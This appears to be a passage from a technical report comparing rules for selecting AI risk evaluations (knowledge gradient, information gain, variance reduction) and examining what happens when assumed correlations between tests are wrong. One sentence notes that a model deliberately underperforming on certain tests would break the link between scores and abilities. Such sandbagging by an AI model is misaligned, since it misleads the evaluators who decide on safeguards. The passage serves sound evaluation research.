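Qu and colleagues prove that for the same estimates and update sizes, a test's value falls as the degrees of freedom rise. Known correlations correspond to infinite degrees of freedom, so they conclude that a test is worth more when the correlations are unknown.

This conclusion depends on how one compares the two distributions. The theorem describes the t variable as having a variance of 1, but Qu's proof uses the ordinary t-distribution, whose variance is m/(m − 2). With five degrees of freedom that is 1.67, so part of the extra value comes from larger expected movements. The table separates the effect of the larger variance from the effect of the distribution's shape, for a single decision with an update size of 1.

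| Distance to the threshold | Normal | t, as in the proof | t, rescaled to a variance of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.399 | 0.475 | 0.368 |
| 1 | 0.083 | 0.148 | 0.080 |
| 2 | 0.008 | 0.045 | 0.018 |
| 3 | 0.0004 | 0.015 | 0.005 |

With equal variances, the heavier tails make a test worth slightly less when the estimate is close to the threshold and much more when it is far away. In the example with three risks, the software test is worth 0.004 units for the nearly settled software decision, but would be worth 0.011 with a rescaled t-distribution. An evaluator who is unsure of the variances should therefore be slower to dismiss tests of distant thresholds, although the value in this example is still small.

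The extra value comes from not knowing the variances, and uncertainty about a correlation alone doesn't produce it. Suppose the evaluator knows the variances but thinks the correlation between software work and cyberattack is equally likely to be 0.8 or 0. A software score has the same distribution in both cases, so it gives no evidence about which is right, and the cyberattack estimate moves by the average of the two possible updates. The test is worth 0.070 units to the cyberattack decision, the same as if the evaluator knew the correlation was 0.4. If the evaluator were sure it was 0.8, the test would be worth 0.179. Doubt that a correlation exists is therefore a reason to value indirect tests less.

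### Learning from one model to the next

The simple update for complete observations suits AI evaluation better when each observation is a whole model. Once an evaluator has tested a model thoroughly on every question, the model's results form a complete observation, and the products of their deviations are evidence about the correlations for later models.

For instance, suppose the prior carries the weight of 20 earlier models (b = q = 20), with variances of 1 and a correlation of 0.8 between software work and cyberattack. If a new model is one standard deviation above the mean on software work and one below it on cyberattack, the estimated correlation falls to 0.72. An evaluator who believed that training methods had changed might count the earlier models as only five, and the same result would then lower the correlation to 0.54.

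## Decision value compared with other rules for selecting AI evaluations

An evaluator who has a covariance matrix can choose the next test with the knowledge gradient or with other rules. Most published systems for testing AI models are designed to produce accurate scores rather than better decisions, although several represent correlated beliefs in much the same way. Their rules are easier to set up because they need no decision thresholds or severity weights, and for some decisions they choose exactly the same tests as the knowledge gradient.

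### Rules that reduce uncertainty

Afkanpour and colleagues, who evaluate mathematical skills with a Gaussian process, tried two rules for choosing tests. MacKay's rule (1992) picks the question with the largest variance. Cohn's rule (1996) picks the test that most reduces the total variance of all the questions. Test x reduces this total by Σ_j s_j(x)², the sum of the squared update sizes, so Cohn's rule includes spillover to other questions, unlike MacKay's.

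Information gain measures uncertainty by entropy, which for a normal belief is half the logarithm of the variance plus a constant. The information gain about one quantity is therefore half the logarithm of its variance before the test divided by its variance afterwards. For all the questions taken together, the gain from test x is

½ log(1 + Σ_xx / λ)

This formula contains no covariances. A test of question x gives information about other questions only through x, so the information about x already includes everything the score could reveal about the rest. If all the tests are equally noisy, this rule and MacKay's lead to the same choice. Correlations still indirectly affect later choices, because earlier tests lower the variances of related questions.

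### When information gain and the knowledge gradient agree

Suppose the evaluator has a single decision between two actions, and the net benefit of acting is a weighted sum of the questions, Σ_j w_j θ_j, minus a threshold. This was the set-up for the decision about release. Let S be the absolute update size of a test for the weighted sum. The knowledge gradient is S f(−gap/S), and because the derivative of f is Φ, its derivative with respect to S is

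f(−gap/S) + (gap/S) Φ(−gap/S) = φ(gap/S)

This is always positive, and the gap is the same for every test, so the test with the largest S has the highest knowledge gradient.

Now let V be the variance of the weighted sum before the test. The test lowers it to V − S², so the information gain about the sum is

½ log[V / (V − S²)]

The information a test gives about the total also rises with S. If the tests cost the same, the information-gain and knowledge-gradient rules both choose the one with the largest S, however far the estimate is from the threshold. A rule that minimises the variance of the total makes the same choice. In the release example, the software test gives 0.48 bits of information about the total and has a knowledge gradient of 0.47 units, while each of the other tests gives 0.31 bits and has a knowledge gradient of 0.37 units.

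The two measures can rank the tests differently when costs differ, because they rise with S at different rates. When each measure is divided by cost, the software test ranks first by knowledge gradient until it costs 29 percent more than the others, and by information gain until it costs 55 percent more. Information gain also doesn't show when to stop testing. If the estimated total were 10 units below the threshold, the software test would still provide 0.48 bits of information, but running it would be worth practically nothing.

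### When the rules disagree

Most risk evaluators face several decisions, and some are nearly settled. If the estimate for AI research in the three-risk example were −2.0 instead of −0.2, with everything else the same, the evaluator would already be almost sure to leave out the safeguards for that risk.

| Rule | Test 1 (software work) | Test 2 (cyberattack) | Test 3 (AI research) |
|---|---|---|---|
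| Variance of the tested question | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Information about all three questions, in bits | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Total variance reduction | 1.14 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Knowledge gradient | 0.184 | 0.236 | 0.071 |

Before the change, both rules ranked the software test first. Total variance reduction still does, but the knowledge gradient now ranks the cyberattack test first. Much of the uncertainty the software test removes is about AI research, and removing it no longer helps because hardly any result could raise that estimate to zero.

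An evaluator following Cohn's rule can repeat the mistake. After one software test, a second would reduce the total variance by 0.380, compared with 0.374 for either of the other tests, so the evaluator would choose the software test again. The two software tests together are worth 0.224 units, less than a single cyberattack test.

The knowledge gradient and variance reduction can rank evaluations differently even when every estimate is exactly at its threshold. Each decision then adds about 0.4 times the size of its update to the knowledge gradient, whereas variance reduction adds up the squared updates. Suppose a specialised test would move one estimate by 1 unit and a broad test would move three estimates by 0.5 each. The specialised test reduces total variance more, by 1 compared with 0.75, but its knowledge gradient is 0.40 units, compared with 0.60 for the broad test. Variance reduction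 undervalues small updates because it squares them, and spillover often consists of many small updates.

Variance rules also don't use the scores, so with normal beliefs and a fixed covariance matrix, the evaluator could choose the whole sequence of tests in advance. This makes it easier to run tests in parallel, but a surprising score can't change which tests come next, whereas a high software score did so under the knowledge gradient in the original example.

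One remedy is to seek information about the decision itself. *Large Language Model Selection with Limited Annotations* (Durmazkeser, Okanovic et al., 2026) does this for an organisation choosing one language model from many. Its rule selects the queries that produce the most disagreement among the models most likely to be best, and human annotators supply the correct answers. Across 23 datasets, the rule identified the best model with up to 81.8 percent fewer annotations than the strongest alternative.

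The information gained about a decision still doesn't measure how much a wrong decision would lose. Suppose the estimates for two risks are both at their thresholds, with standard deviations of 0.1 and 2, and an exact test is available for each. Either test would show which action is right and so gain exactly one bit. But the first test is worth 0.04 units and the second is worth 0.80, because a wrong decision about the first risk would lose little.

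Uncertainty rules have an advantage with pass/fail results. Suppose an evaluator estimates a pass rate of 10 percent, from evidence worth 20 tasks, and the decision threshold is 20 percent. One more pass would raise the estimate only to 14 percent, so the knowledge gradient of a single task is exactly zero, even though the true rate has an 8 percent chance of exceeding the threshold. *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (2026) describes the same problem in choosing the best few options and notes that the knowledge gradient then needs a fallback rule, such as random choice. Treating several tasks as one test also avoids the problem, since three passes in a row would raise the estimate to 22 percent. If every available test still has a value of zero but the evaluator must use up a fixed budget, total variance reduction is a sensible way to break the tie.

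### Covering many benchmarks

Developers often want to run a few benchmarks and predict the rest. Smola compared rules for choosing those few on 11 score matrices, estimating the correlations from some models and predicting the scores of others. Two of the rules reward coverage, meaning how well the chosen benchmarks predict all the benchmarks:

- Explained variance adds up the share of each benchmark's variance that the chosen ones jointly explain. For exact, standardised scores, this is the same as total variance reduction.
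- Facility location credits each benchmark only with its correlation with the best single predictor among those chosen.

The other rules were two information rules, entropy and mutual information, and several simple baselines. The entropy rule selects a set of benchmarks whose scores are jointly hard to predict. Mutual information measures how much the scores on the chosen benchmarks reduce uncertainty about the scores on the rest. The table shows the share of variance explained by the predictions after each rule had chosen five benchmarks. A negative figure means the predictions were worse than guessing the average.

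| Score matrix | Facility location | Explained variance | Mutual information | Entropy | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU subjects | 0.919 | 0.920 | 0.906 | 0.913 | 0.890 |
| Text-embedding tasks | 0.767 | 0.790 | 0.767 | 0.746 | 0.744 |
| Nine pooled leaderboards | 0.614 | 0.593 | 0.465 | 0.503 | 0.563 |
| BenchPress | 0.053 | −0.085 | −0.059 | −0.300 | 0.120 |

Across all the matrices and three selection sizes, facility location significantly outperformed each information rule in 15 of 32 comparisons and was never significantly worse. It performed almost the same as explained variance. On BenchPress, where the estimated correlations were unreliable, no rule was significantly better than random choice.

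Smola's explanation is that the information rules select for the wrong property. The entropy rule adds whichever benchmark the chosen ones predict worst, which may be an outlier that predicts nothing else because it resembles nothing else. The mutual information rule favours benchmarks that are easy to predict from the others. On the pooled leaderboards, it usually chose the overall score on Arena-Hard-Auto, a chat benchmark, first. According to the estimated correlations, the other benchmarks together explained 95 percent of the variance in this score, but the score alone explained only 17 percent of the variance in the others. The explained variance rule usually started with the astronomy subject of MMLU, which explained 53 percent of the variance in the other benchmarks.

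Both information rules also depend on ratios of variances, so halving a tiny uncertainty counts as much as halving a large one. Mutual information is especially sensitive to the smallest eigenvalues of the correlation matrix, which are the hardest to estimate from sparse data. But poor estimates cannot fully explain why both rules trailed, because they also trailed on MMLU, where no scores were missing.

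An earlier version of Smola's paper recommended mutual information because it beat entropy when choosing a few benchmarks. That result turned out to depend on entropy's first choice, where rounding error had been breaking a tie. Standardised benchmarks all have the same variance, so they tie for first place, just as the three tests tie at 0.5 bits in the table above.

The coverage rules are closer to what a risk evaluator needs, because they reward a test for its effect on other questions. But they weight all benchmarks equally and don't account for thresholds. When Smola left a group of benchmarks off the list to be predicted, the selected benchmarks predicted that group no better than randomly chosen ones did. An evaluator who uses a coverage rule should therefore include every risk question in the sum, even those that no test measures directly.

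Smola also found that facility location did much better when it accounted for the length of each subject's test. With a budget of 1 percent of MMLU's questions, it explained 84 percent of the variance with this adjustment and 37 percent without it. Random choice explained 71 percent.

### BayesAME: estimating one benchmark score

Cordero Encinar, Cemgil and colleagues (2026), in *BayesAME*, describe a system from Google DeepMind that estimates a model's score on a whole benchmark from some of its items. They released it in July 2026. It works as follows:

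1. Collect the scores of earlier models on every item, and group items on which those models all had identical scores.
2. Give the new model an unknown ability for each group, with a joint normal prior. The prior mean is the earlier models' average score on the group. The correlation between two groups is exp(−β d²), where d² is the average squared difference between the earlier models' scores on them.
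3. Run the item with the largest expected information gain about the full benchmark score.
4. Update the abilities, and from time to time re-estimate β and the prior variance from the new model's scores.
5. Stop when the estimated score has stayed within a narrow range for a set number of items and its 95 percent interval is narrower than a limit chosen by the user.

The third step avoids the weakness that Smola found in information rules. A benchmark score is an average, which is a weighted sum, and information gain about a weighted sum favours the same items as variance reduction. By the argument above, information gain also favours the same items as the knowledge gradient if one decision depends on whether the average exceeds a threshold. The stopping rule, however, may keep testing a model whose score is obviously far from the threshold, or stop when one more item could still change the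 decision.

BayesAME chooses items at random if the groups are too coarse. With few earlier models and pass/fail scores, hundreds of items can have identical past results, yet some of them may be much harder for the new model than others. Choosing by information gain could then sample the groups unevenly and distort the estimate, whereas random choice samples each group in proportion to its size.

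Cordero Encinar and colleagues tested the system on seven benchmarks, each with records from between 44 and 448 models. They held out ten models at a time, choosing them at random in some experiments and taking the ten strongest in others. The table separates two sources of improvement, using half of the available earlier models. The error measure, for which lower is better, covers every possible stopping point and gives late errors more weight. Continuous scores use the probability that the model assigned to the right answer.

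| Benchmark | Random items, plain average | Random items, BayesAME's estimates | Chosen items, BayesAME's estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA, pass/fail | 76.5 | 66.4 | 61.5 |
| GPQA, continuous | 45.3 | 34.4 | 30.6 |
| BBH, continuous | 35.2 | 17.5 | 13.0 |
| MMLU-Pro, continuous | 27.8 | 17.1 | 13.1 |
| MMLU-Pro, continuous, strongest models held out | 40.8 | 31.1 | 26.8 |

In these five cases, between two-thirds and four-fifths of the improvement came from using earlier models' records to interpret the scores, and the rest came from choosing the items. Across the paper's main comparison, BayesAME chose items by information gain in 16 cases, and in each case its error was 1 to 27 percent lower than with random items.

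More complicated versions did not help. Looking several items ahead gave similar results, adding embeddings of the questions brought no real improvement, and modelling pass rates on the logit scale was slower and less accurate. The logit result comes from benchmarks with many items, so a Gaussian model may still be unreliable for a dangerous skill with a handful of tasks and almost no successes.

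### ProEval and ACE: Gaussian processes for scores and failures

*ProEval* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), another Google DeepMind system, both estimates scores and searches for failures. It starts from a Gaussian process fitted to earlier evaluations. The covariance between two questions comes directly from earlier models' scores if those models have answered the same questions, and otherwise from embeddings of the questions. ProEval can also sort models into groups with similar records and use only the group that contains the new model. It gives no estimate if that group has fewer than three models.

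To estimate a score, ProEval repeatedly chooses the question that most reduces the variance of the average. Huang and colleagues tested it on nine benchmarks, including several on safety that compared models' judgements of harmful content with human ones. In their main comparison, the system could use only 1 percent of each benchmark to estimate the failure rate of Gemini 2.5 Flash. Averaging their results over the nine benchmarks gives the following errors:

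| Method | Average error in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Random questions, plain average | 6.7 |
| Random questions, correlated beliefs from past scores | 2.7 |
| Chosen questions, correlated beliefs from past scores | 1.5 |
| The same, for a model with no earlier results | 1.9 |
| Chosen questions, new model and new benchmark, correlations from question text | 7.1 |

Again, most of the improvement came from using past results to interpret the scores. The last row shows that without past scores on the benchmark, the method beat random sampling on six of the nine benchmarks, but its errors on the others were large enough to make its average error slightly higher than random sampling's. This is a concern for risk evaluators, whose tests are often new and therefore lack past scores.

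The BayesAME paper also tested ProEval, which had a larger error than the plain average of random items in 23 of 24 cases. However, the paper's error measure gives more weight to late errors, while ProEval's own results are for very small samples. The paper also used a version of ProEval that did not sort the earlier models into groups. The two sets of results are compatible if ProEval's prior is very useful for the first few questions but harmful later.

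To search for failures, ProEval picks the most uncertain questions among those the model could plausibly fail. It can give these to a language model as examples for writing harder questions, while a separate rule varies the topic. Huang and colleagues report failure rates about two to five times as high as those of other methods that generate questions with a language model. A list of varied failures helps a developer who wants to fix them, but if the developer has already decided to add safeguards, finding more failures of the same kind has no value for that decision.

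ACE, a system by Afkanpour and colleagues at the Vector Institute, chooses skills to test instead of single questions. The language model o4-mini divided mathematics into 78 skills in 10 areas and wrote 8,529 problems with solutions. ACE links the skills through embeddings of their descriptions and chooses the next skill to test with MacKay's or Cohn's rule.

Afkanpour and colleagues tested the rules on scores for another model, o3-mini, using half the skills for learning and half for checking the predictions. The prediction error fell at a similar rate under both rules, but Cohn's reduced the Gaussian process's uncertainty faster. This is weak evidence for Cohn's rule, because the rule is designed to reduce that uncertainty. The experiment compared the two rules only with each other, so it does not show how much either would improve on testing skills at random.

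### Adapting without sharing information

An evaluator can choose tests adaptively without assuming correlations. In *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, Kher, Wu and colleagues (2026) keep a separate belief about each prompt's pass rate, because a model may respond differently each time it is given the same prompt. They update each belief only when they run that prompt.

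The aim is to count the prompts whose pass rate exceeds a threshold. If γ is the probability that a prompt's rate is below the threshold, that prompt contributes γ(1 − γ) to the variance of the count. The rule runs the prompt expected to reduce this variance most. Like the knowledge gradient, it uses few runs on prompts that are clearly on one side of the threshold, but it differs in giving a rate just over the threshold the same importance as one far over it.

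Compared with cycling through the prompts in order, the rule needed 43 to 44 percent fewer runs on two benchmarks for AI agents and over 50 percent fewer on MT-Bench, which compares the answers of two chatbots. On JailbreakBench, which measures how often a model refuses harmful requests, it needed no fewer runs with a threshold of 95 percent. The model refused most prompts nearly every time, and confirming that a refusal rate is above 95 percent takes many runs, so the rule ran much the same prompts as the cycle. With thresholds of 80 percent or lower, a few runs were enough for most prompts, and the rule needed 54 to 84 percent fewer runs than the cycle.

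Kher and colleagues note that a Gaussian process could link the prompts, but they treat them as independent to avoid extra assumptions and computation. Independence works well when each run is cheap and the evaluator can try every prompt several times. It suits expensive risk tests less well, because an untested question keeps its prior estimate regardless of the results on other questions.

*Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues, 2025) shares information within a benchmark but not between benchmarks. It estimates one ability per benchmark and chooses items by Fisher information, a measure of how precisely an item would determine that ability. Among items that separate strong and weak models equally well, Fisher information is highest for those the model has an even chance of passing. On MMLU, the method gave more valid and more stable results than random selection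 while using a fiftieth as many items. The researchers also tried estimating a single ability across all six benchmarks and using statistical models with several abilities, but both worked less well. A developer with one decision per benchmark would lose little by using this method, but would gain nothing from spillover between benchmarks.

Maji and Ghose Chowdhury (2026) also used severity weights in adaptive testing. In *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation*, they tested an airline customer service agent on 70 scenarios and scored the impact of a failure from 1, for a simple lookup, to 5, for an irreversible action. Their system predicts the failure rate of untested scenarios from features such as whether they involve a payment. It then uses Thompson sampling to choose what to run. For each scenario, it draws a failure rate at random from the current belief and multiplies it by the impact score,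 then runs the scenario with the highest product.

With 50 trials, the system found 86 percent of the impact-weighted failures that a perfectly informed tester could have found, compared with 25 percent when trials were spread evenly. Without the shared features it found 82 percent, so most of the advantage came from the impact scores and adapting to results. Each new failure of the same scenario counts again, so rerunning a scenario that often fails raises the score. But an evaluator who already knew that a payment scenario usually fails would learn little from a tenth run, and the knowledge gradient would give that run almost no value.

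### Published uses of the knowledge gradient on language models

The closest published use of a correlated knowledge gradient in this field is in *A Sequential Optimal Learning Approach to Automated Prompt Engineering*, where Wang, Moazeni and Klabjan (2025) search for the prompt that makes a language model most accurate on a task. They use a linear belief model whose features include a prompt's template and the examples it contains. There are too many combinations of features to list, so they find the prompt with the highest knowledge gradient by solving a series of optimisation problems.

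In tests with GPT-3.5, the method found good prompts within 30 trials. It outperformed Thompson sampling and a policy that always tried the prompt that looked best, as well as two existing systems for improving prompts. Its advantage was largest on difficult tasks where accuracy was uncertain and depended heavily on the prompt. A risk evaluator could use it to choose prompts for a test, since weak prompts can make a dangerous model look harmless, but it does not help decide which risk to test.

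No one appears to have published a case of using a correlated knowledge gradient to choose among tests of dangerous capabilities, although the problem fits the method. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes such tests as evidence about whether a model is near a capability threshold, and says that evaluators cannot run them constantly. It also says that thresholds may be fairly abstract, which is a practical obstacle because the knowledge gradient requires a numerical distance between the estimate and the threshold.

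A developer could take a prior built from earlier models, as in BayesAME or ProEval, and replace the variance of the average score with one term for each risk decision. This would require a threshold and a severity weight for each risk, but no new statistical method.

The developer could also check whether the change is worthwhile before relying on it. With complete records for a set of earlier models, the developer would hide one model's scores at a time, use each rule to choose a few to reveal, and compare the resulting safeguards decisions with those the full record supports. Doing this for every model would show how serious each rule's mistakes are. The hidden models should include some that are newer and stronger than all the models used to build the prior, because the developer will have to decide on safeguards for models like these.

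## What happens when the assumed correlations are wrong

In the three-risk example, the software test is worth 0.323 units, and nearly all of that comes from the assumed correlations of 0.8 with cyberattack and AI research. When an evaluator's beliefs are correct, a free test cannot make their decisions worse on average, because they change a decision only when the evidence favours the change. This guarantee fails when the assumed correlations are wrong. If the software score carries no information about the other two risks, the evaluator will still use it to update those estimates, and some of the updates will reverse a good decision.

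### Surprising scores and fixed variances

Suppose the software test returns −4.2, four standard deviations below the expected 1.5. Under the prior, the chance of a score this far from the mean is about 1 in 16,000. A broken test, or a model unlike its predecessors, is a much better explanation than bad luck, so the score should make the evaluator doubt the prior. The updating equations allow for neither explanation, because the fall in each variance doesn't depend on the score. They lower the cyberattack estimate from 0.1 to −2.2 and leave a 0.4 percent chance that the cyberattack safeguards would be worth having, even though the evaluator has never tested for that risk.

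A direct test changes the cyberattack estimate, but it also reduces the uncertainty further, lowering the variance from 0.68 to 0.40, even if the score is far from the prediction.

### The break-even correlation

Suppose the prior means and variances are right, and only the correlations with software work are wrong. Let d be the distance from an estimate to its decision threshold, s the update size that the evaluator assumes, and t the true update size. Take Z as positive when it moves the estimate towards the threshold. The evaluator reverses the decision when Z exceeds d/s, which has a probability of Φ(−d/s). The new action looked worse by d before the test, and the score is real evidence in its favour only to the extent of tZ, so the true expected gain from switching is −d + tZ. Averaging over every Z above d/s gives

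true value = t φ(d/s) − d Φ(−d/s)

If t equals s, this is the ordinary knowledge gradient. If the questions are unrelated, t is zero and only the loss remains. The software test has a 43 percent chance of reversing the cyberattack decision, with an average loss of 0.1 when it does, and a 36 percent chance of reversing the AI research decision, with an average loss of 0.2. The expected losses are therefore 0.043 and 0.072. The test still gains 0.004 on the software decision, so its true value is −0.111 units, and the evaluator would do better to skip it even if it were free.

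If software work has a true correlation of r with both of the other risks, t is r/√2 for each. The first term of the formula then adds 0.278r for cyberattack and 0.265r for AI research, so

true value of test 1 = −0.111 + 0.543r

This is zero at r = 0.20. The table compares an evaluator who wrongly assumes a correlation of 0.8 with one who knows the true correlation. It also gives the true value of the cyberattack test (test 2). The correlation between cyberattack and AI research is 0.4 throughout.

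| True correlation with software work | Test 1, assuming 0.8 | Test 1, knowing the true correlation | Test 2, assuming 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.111 | 0.004 | 0.269 |
| 0.2 | −0.002 | 0.029 | 0.271 |
| 0.4 | 0.106 | 0.114 | 0.272 |
| 0.6 | 0.215 | 0.216 | 0.274 |
| 0.8 | 0.323 | 0.323 | 0.276 |

Moderately overestimating the correlation does little harm once the evaluator has run the test. Assuming 0.8 when the true correlation is 0.6 loses about 0.001 units. The losses are serious when the true correlation is close to zero or has the opposite sign. At a true correlation of −0.4, running test 1 would lose 0.328 units, about as much as the evaluator expected to gain. The choice of test is more sensitive to overestimates, because test 1 is better than test 2 only if the true correlation is above 0.71.

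The break-even point also depends on how far each estimate is from its decision threshold. When an estimate is exactly at the threshold, the evaluator has no reason to prefer either action, so any positive correlation helps. When it is one assumed update size away, at least 66 percent of the assumed correlation has to be real for the test to help, and at two update sizes, at least 84 percent. However, decisions far from the threshold seldom change, so mistakes about them cause little loss on average. When there is no true correlation, the expected loss is largest at a distance of about 0.75 update sizes, where it is 0.17 times the assumed update size.

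### Why a new model may not follow the old pattern

A new model may be stronger than every model used to estimate the correlations. If the best earlier models scored 95 percent on a software benchmark, the new one can score at most 5 points higher, however much better it is. The relationship between skills can also change at higher levels. If a cyberattack requires several skills at once, for example, success could stay rare across many generations of models and then rise quickly.

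Developers can also train a model for one skill. If extra training on software tasks raises the software score by 2 units and changes nothing else, the evaluator in the example will raise the cyberattack and AI research estimates by 0.8 each, even though those abilities have not changed. Training on cyberattack alone is more dangerous, because the evaluator cannot detect it from the software score.

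Changes in tools and prompting have similar effects. Suppose the earlier scores came from simple prompts, and the evaluator now gives the model tools to run code and search the web. Its score on software tasks may rise although the model is no more capable, and the same tools may help much less with AI research. A model that deliberately underperforms on certain tests would also break the link between its scores and its abilities.

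### Evidence from stronger models

*How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) measured how much prediction error grows when the new models are stronger than the earlier ones. It compared 11 methods of predicting a model's full benchmark score from its answers to a few questions, using 19 benchmarks with records from at least 84 models each. In one set of trials, the models were split at random into earlier and new ones. In the other, the weakest half served as the earlier models and the strongest 30 percent as the new ones. The table gives average errors in percentage points.

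| Method | Similar models, 50 questions | Stronger models, 50 questions | Stronger models, 200 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random questions, plain average | 4.8 | 4.6 | 2.0 |
| Regression on the best of 10,000 random sets of questions | 2.7 | 12.8 | 11.1 |
| AIPW | 3.3 | 4.0 | 2.0 |

The regression was the best method for similar models, but for stronger models it did worse than the plain average on every benchmark. Asking four times as many questions hardly helped, because the errors came from a relationship that no longer held, not from too little data.

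AIPW (augmented inverse propensity weighting) held up because it uses the earlier models only for a correction. It starts with the new model's average on n random questions out of N, then adds

(1 − n/N) × (average prediction for the other questions − average prediction for the questions asked)

If all the predictions are too low by the same amount, the error cancels. AIPW beat the plain average on 18 of the 19 benchmarks with stronger models, although its average advantage shrank from 30 percent to 13 percent.

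Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, found the same pattern on seven benchmarks. Their method was the most accurate for similar models, but its error rose from 1.9 to 11.4 when the new models were stronger. The error of the plain average rose from 3.5 to 3.8. Holding out all the models from one family barely changed their method's error. So within a single benchmark, the error seems to grow much less when a new model comes from an unfamiliar developer than when it is stronger.

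Cordero Encinar and colleagues presented BayesAME partly in response to Zhang and colleagues' pessimism. They held out the ten strongest models on each benchmark and discarded the next 20 percent to create a gap. BayesAME used half of the remaining models as its earlier models and still had a lower error than the plain average in all 12 comparisons, by 10 to 50 percent.

But their results also confirm that other ways of using past scores can fail badly. The table below gives their error measure on IFEval, a test of following instructions. The measure counts late errors more heavily.

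| Method | Similar models | Stronger models |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 72 | 65 |
| BayesAME | 50 | 58 |
| ProEval | 79 | 1,017 |

A likely reason for the difference is that BayesAME re-estimates the strength of its correlations from the new model's own scores, while the version of ProEval in this comparison took its covariances directly from the earlier models. The two papers therefore disagree less than they seem to. Both found that past scores can help with stronger models if the method gives enough weight to the new model's own answers.

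In all these experiments, the new model answered some questions from the benchmark whose results the method predicted, and those answers could correct errors in the prediction. A risk evaluator may not have this safeguard, for example when inferring cyberattack risk from software tests alone.

### Evidence across benchmarks

Smola's tests are closer to the evaluator's problem because they predict scores on some benchmarks from scores on others. One test estimated the correlations from 119 models released before January 2025, then used them to predict 158 later models' remaining scores from their scores on five benchmarks. When the five were chosen by facility location, the predictions explained 64 percent of the variation around the older models' averages.

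Most of that apparent success came from the later models being better overall. The squared errors were almost twice as large as those from guessing the later models' own averages for every model, and none of the selection rules did better than that guess. This is a demanding comparison, since nobody knows a future group's average in advance. But a risk evaluator usually knows that the new model is stronger overall, and needs the correlations to show where it is particularly strong.

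The losses were smaller elsewhere. The same adjustment reduced the share of variance explained from 72 to 37 percent on HELM Lite, a collection of language model benchmarks, and from 73 to 52 percent on text-embedding tasks. Holding out a whole family of models also worsened predictions more across benchmarks than in Bowyer and colleagues' single-benchmark tests. The share of variance explained was 2 percentage points lower than for randomly held-out models on MMLU, 15 lower on text-embedding tasks and 34 lower on HELM Lite.

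These figures come from public benchmarks. Nobody can yet say whether correlations between tests of dangerous capabilities last longer or fail sooner, because few models have been given such tests and developers don't publish all the results.

### Overconfident Gaussian processes

Under the formula exp(−ζ d²), similar tests have correlated results. *Why not to use the Gaussian kernel* (2026) shows that with this formula, enough measurements in one small region shrink the variance everywhere, even where there are no measurements. Estimating ζ from the data does not fix this problem.

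Suppose skills lie along a line, exact tests cover positions 0, 0.5 and 1, and skills a distance of 1 apart have a correlation of 0.61. Under the Gaussian formula, the tests reduce the variance of an untested skill at position 2 from 1 to 0.32. Under the rougher formula exp(−d/2), where d is distance, the correlation at a distance of 1 is the same, but the variance falls only to 0.63 because the nearest test is the only one that affects the estimate. An evaluator who builds correlations from test descriptions can switch to a rougher formula with almost no extra work.

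Other researchers have worked out how much wider error bars must be to remain valid when the model is wrong. *Practical and Rigorous Uncertainty Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression* (2021) adds noise variance in proportion to the number of measurements, enlarges the posterior standard deviation, and adds a margin that grows with the size of the measured values. Because of this margin, the scores affect the uncertainty, which they don't in the ordinary update. *Can we trust Bayesian uncertainty quantification from Gaussian process priors* (2019) uses a simpler correction in simulations. It multiplies the width of the intervals by the natural logarithm of the number of measurements, which makes them 2.3 times as wide for ten measurements. *Uncertainty quantification using martingales for misspecified Gaussian processes* (2020) constructs intervals designed to be robust to a wrong prior,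 and illustrates them with a model that assumes a much smoother function than the real one.

More data may not remove the problem. *Sharper Guarantees for Misspecified Kernelized Bandit Optimization* (2026) studies repeated choices in which every measurement has a payoff. Ignoring logarithmic factors, it bounds the total loss after n choices by a multiple of

√(γn) + nε

where γ measures how much there is to learn about the function and ε measures how far the truth departs from the model. Dividing by n shows that the guarantee never rules out an average loss of about ε per choice. The result improves on an earlier bound, in which the second term was larger by a factor of √γ. *Misspecified Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization* (2021) also designs algorithms with enlarged confidence bounds, but leaves guarantees for a wrong Gaussian process prior, which is the evaluator's situation, to future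 work.

### Adding variance or shrinking correlations

Wider error bars alone do not protect an evaluator who acts on the best estimate, because the estimate stays the same. Adding variance to each question's own effect has a similar limitation. Suppose the evaluator adds 0.5 to every variance in the three-risk example and keeps the covariances the same. The cyberattack test then ranks first, with 0.36 units to the software test's 0.30, which is a useful shift towards direct testing. But if the evaluator runs the software test anyway, and software work is in fact unrelated to the other risks, the expected loss on those two decisions falls only from 0.115 to 0.107. The evaluator is less sure of the cyberattack estimate, but a software score still moves it nearly as far as before.

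Lowering the covariances works better. If the evaluator halves the assumed correlations from 0.8 to 0.4, the software test loses 0.080 units instead of 0.111 when the true correlations are zero. When the true correlations are 0.8, the test is worth 0.308 units instead of 0.323. Halving therefore saves the evaluator 0.031 units if the true correlations are zero and loses 0.015 if they are 0.8.

### Averaging over several matrices

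An evaluator who cannot decide between two covariance matrices can give each a probability. For the first test, this has much the same effect as shrinking the correlations. Its advantage over shrinking comes later, when scores on different questions show which matrix predicts better.

Suppose the evaluator gives equal weight to a matrix with correlations of 0.8 and one with correlations of zero. The software score is then two standard deviations above its expected value, and the cyberattack score is two standard deviations below. These scores are about 13 times as probable under the second matrix, so the weight on the first falls from 50 to 7 percent. This weakens the spillover between the scores, which could not happen with a single fixed matrix.

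This remedy takes more computation, since the evaluator has to repeat every update and value calculation for each matrix. It also works only if at least one matrix is roughly right. Ten matrices estimated from the same weak models could all be wrong in the same way, so the set should include at least one with very little spillover.

### Checking predictions

The evaluator can also test the correlations by predicting some direct scores before seeing them. Suppose they predict five scores in turn, using all the earlier results each time, and divide each error by its predicted standard deviation. If the model is right, the squared ratios sum to 5 on average and exceed 11.1 only 5 percent of the time. If the real errors are twice as large as predicted, the sum exceeds 11.1 about 74 percent of the time. A single prediction, tested with the same 5 percent false-alarm rate, would reveal the problem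 only 33 percent of the time, so one accurate prediction is only weak evidence that the model is right.

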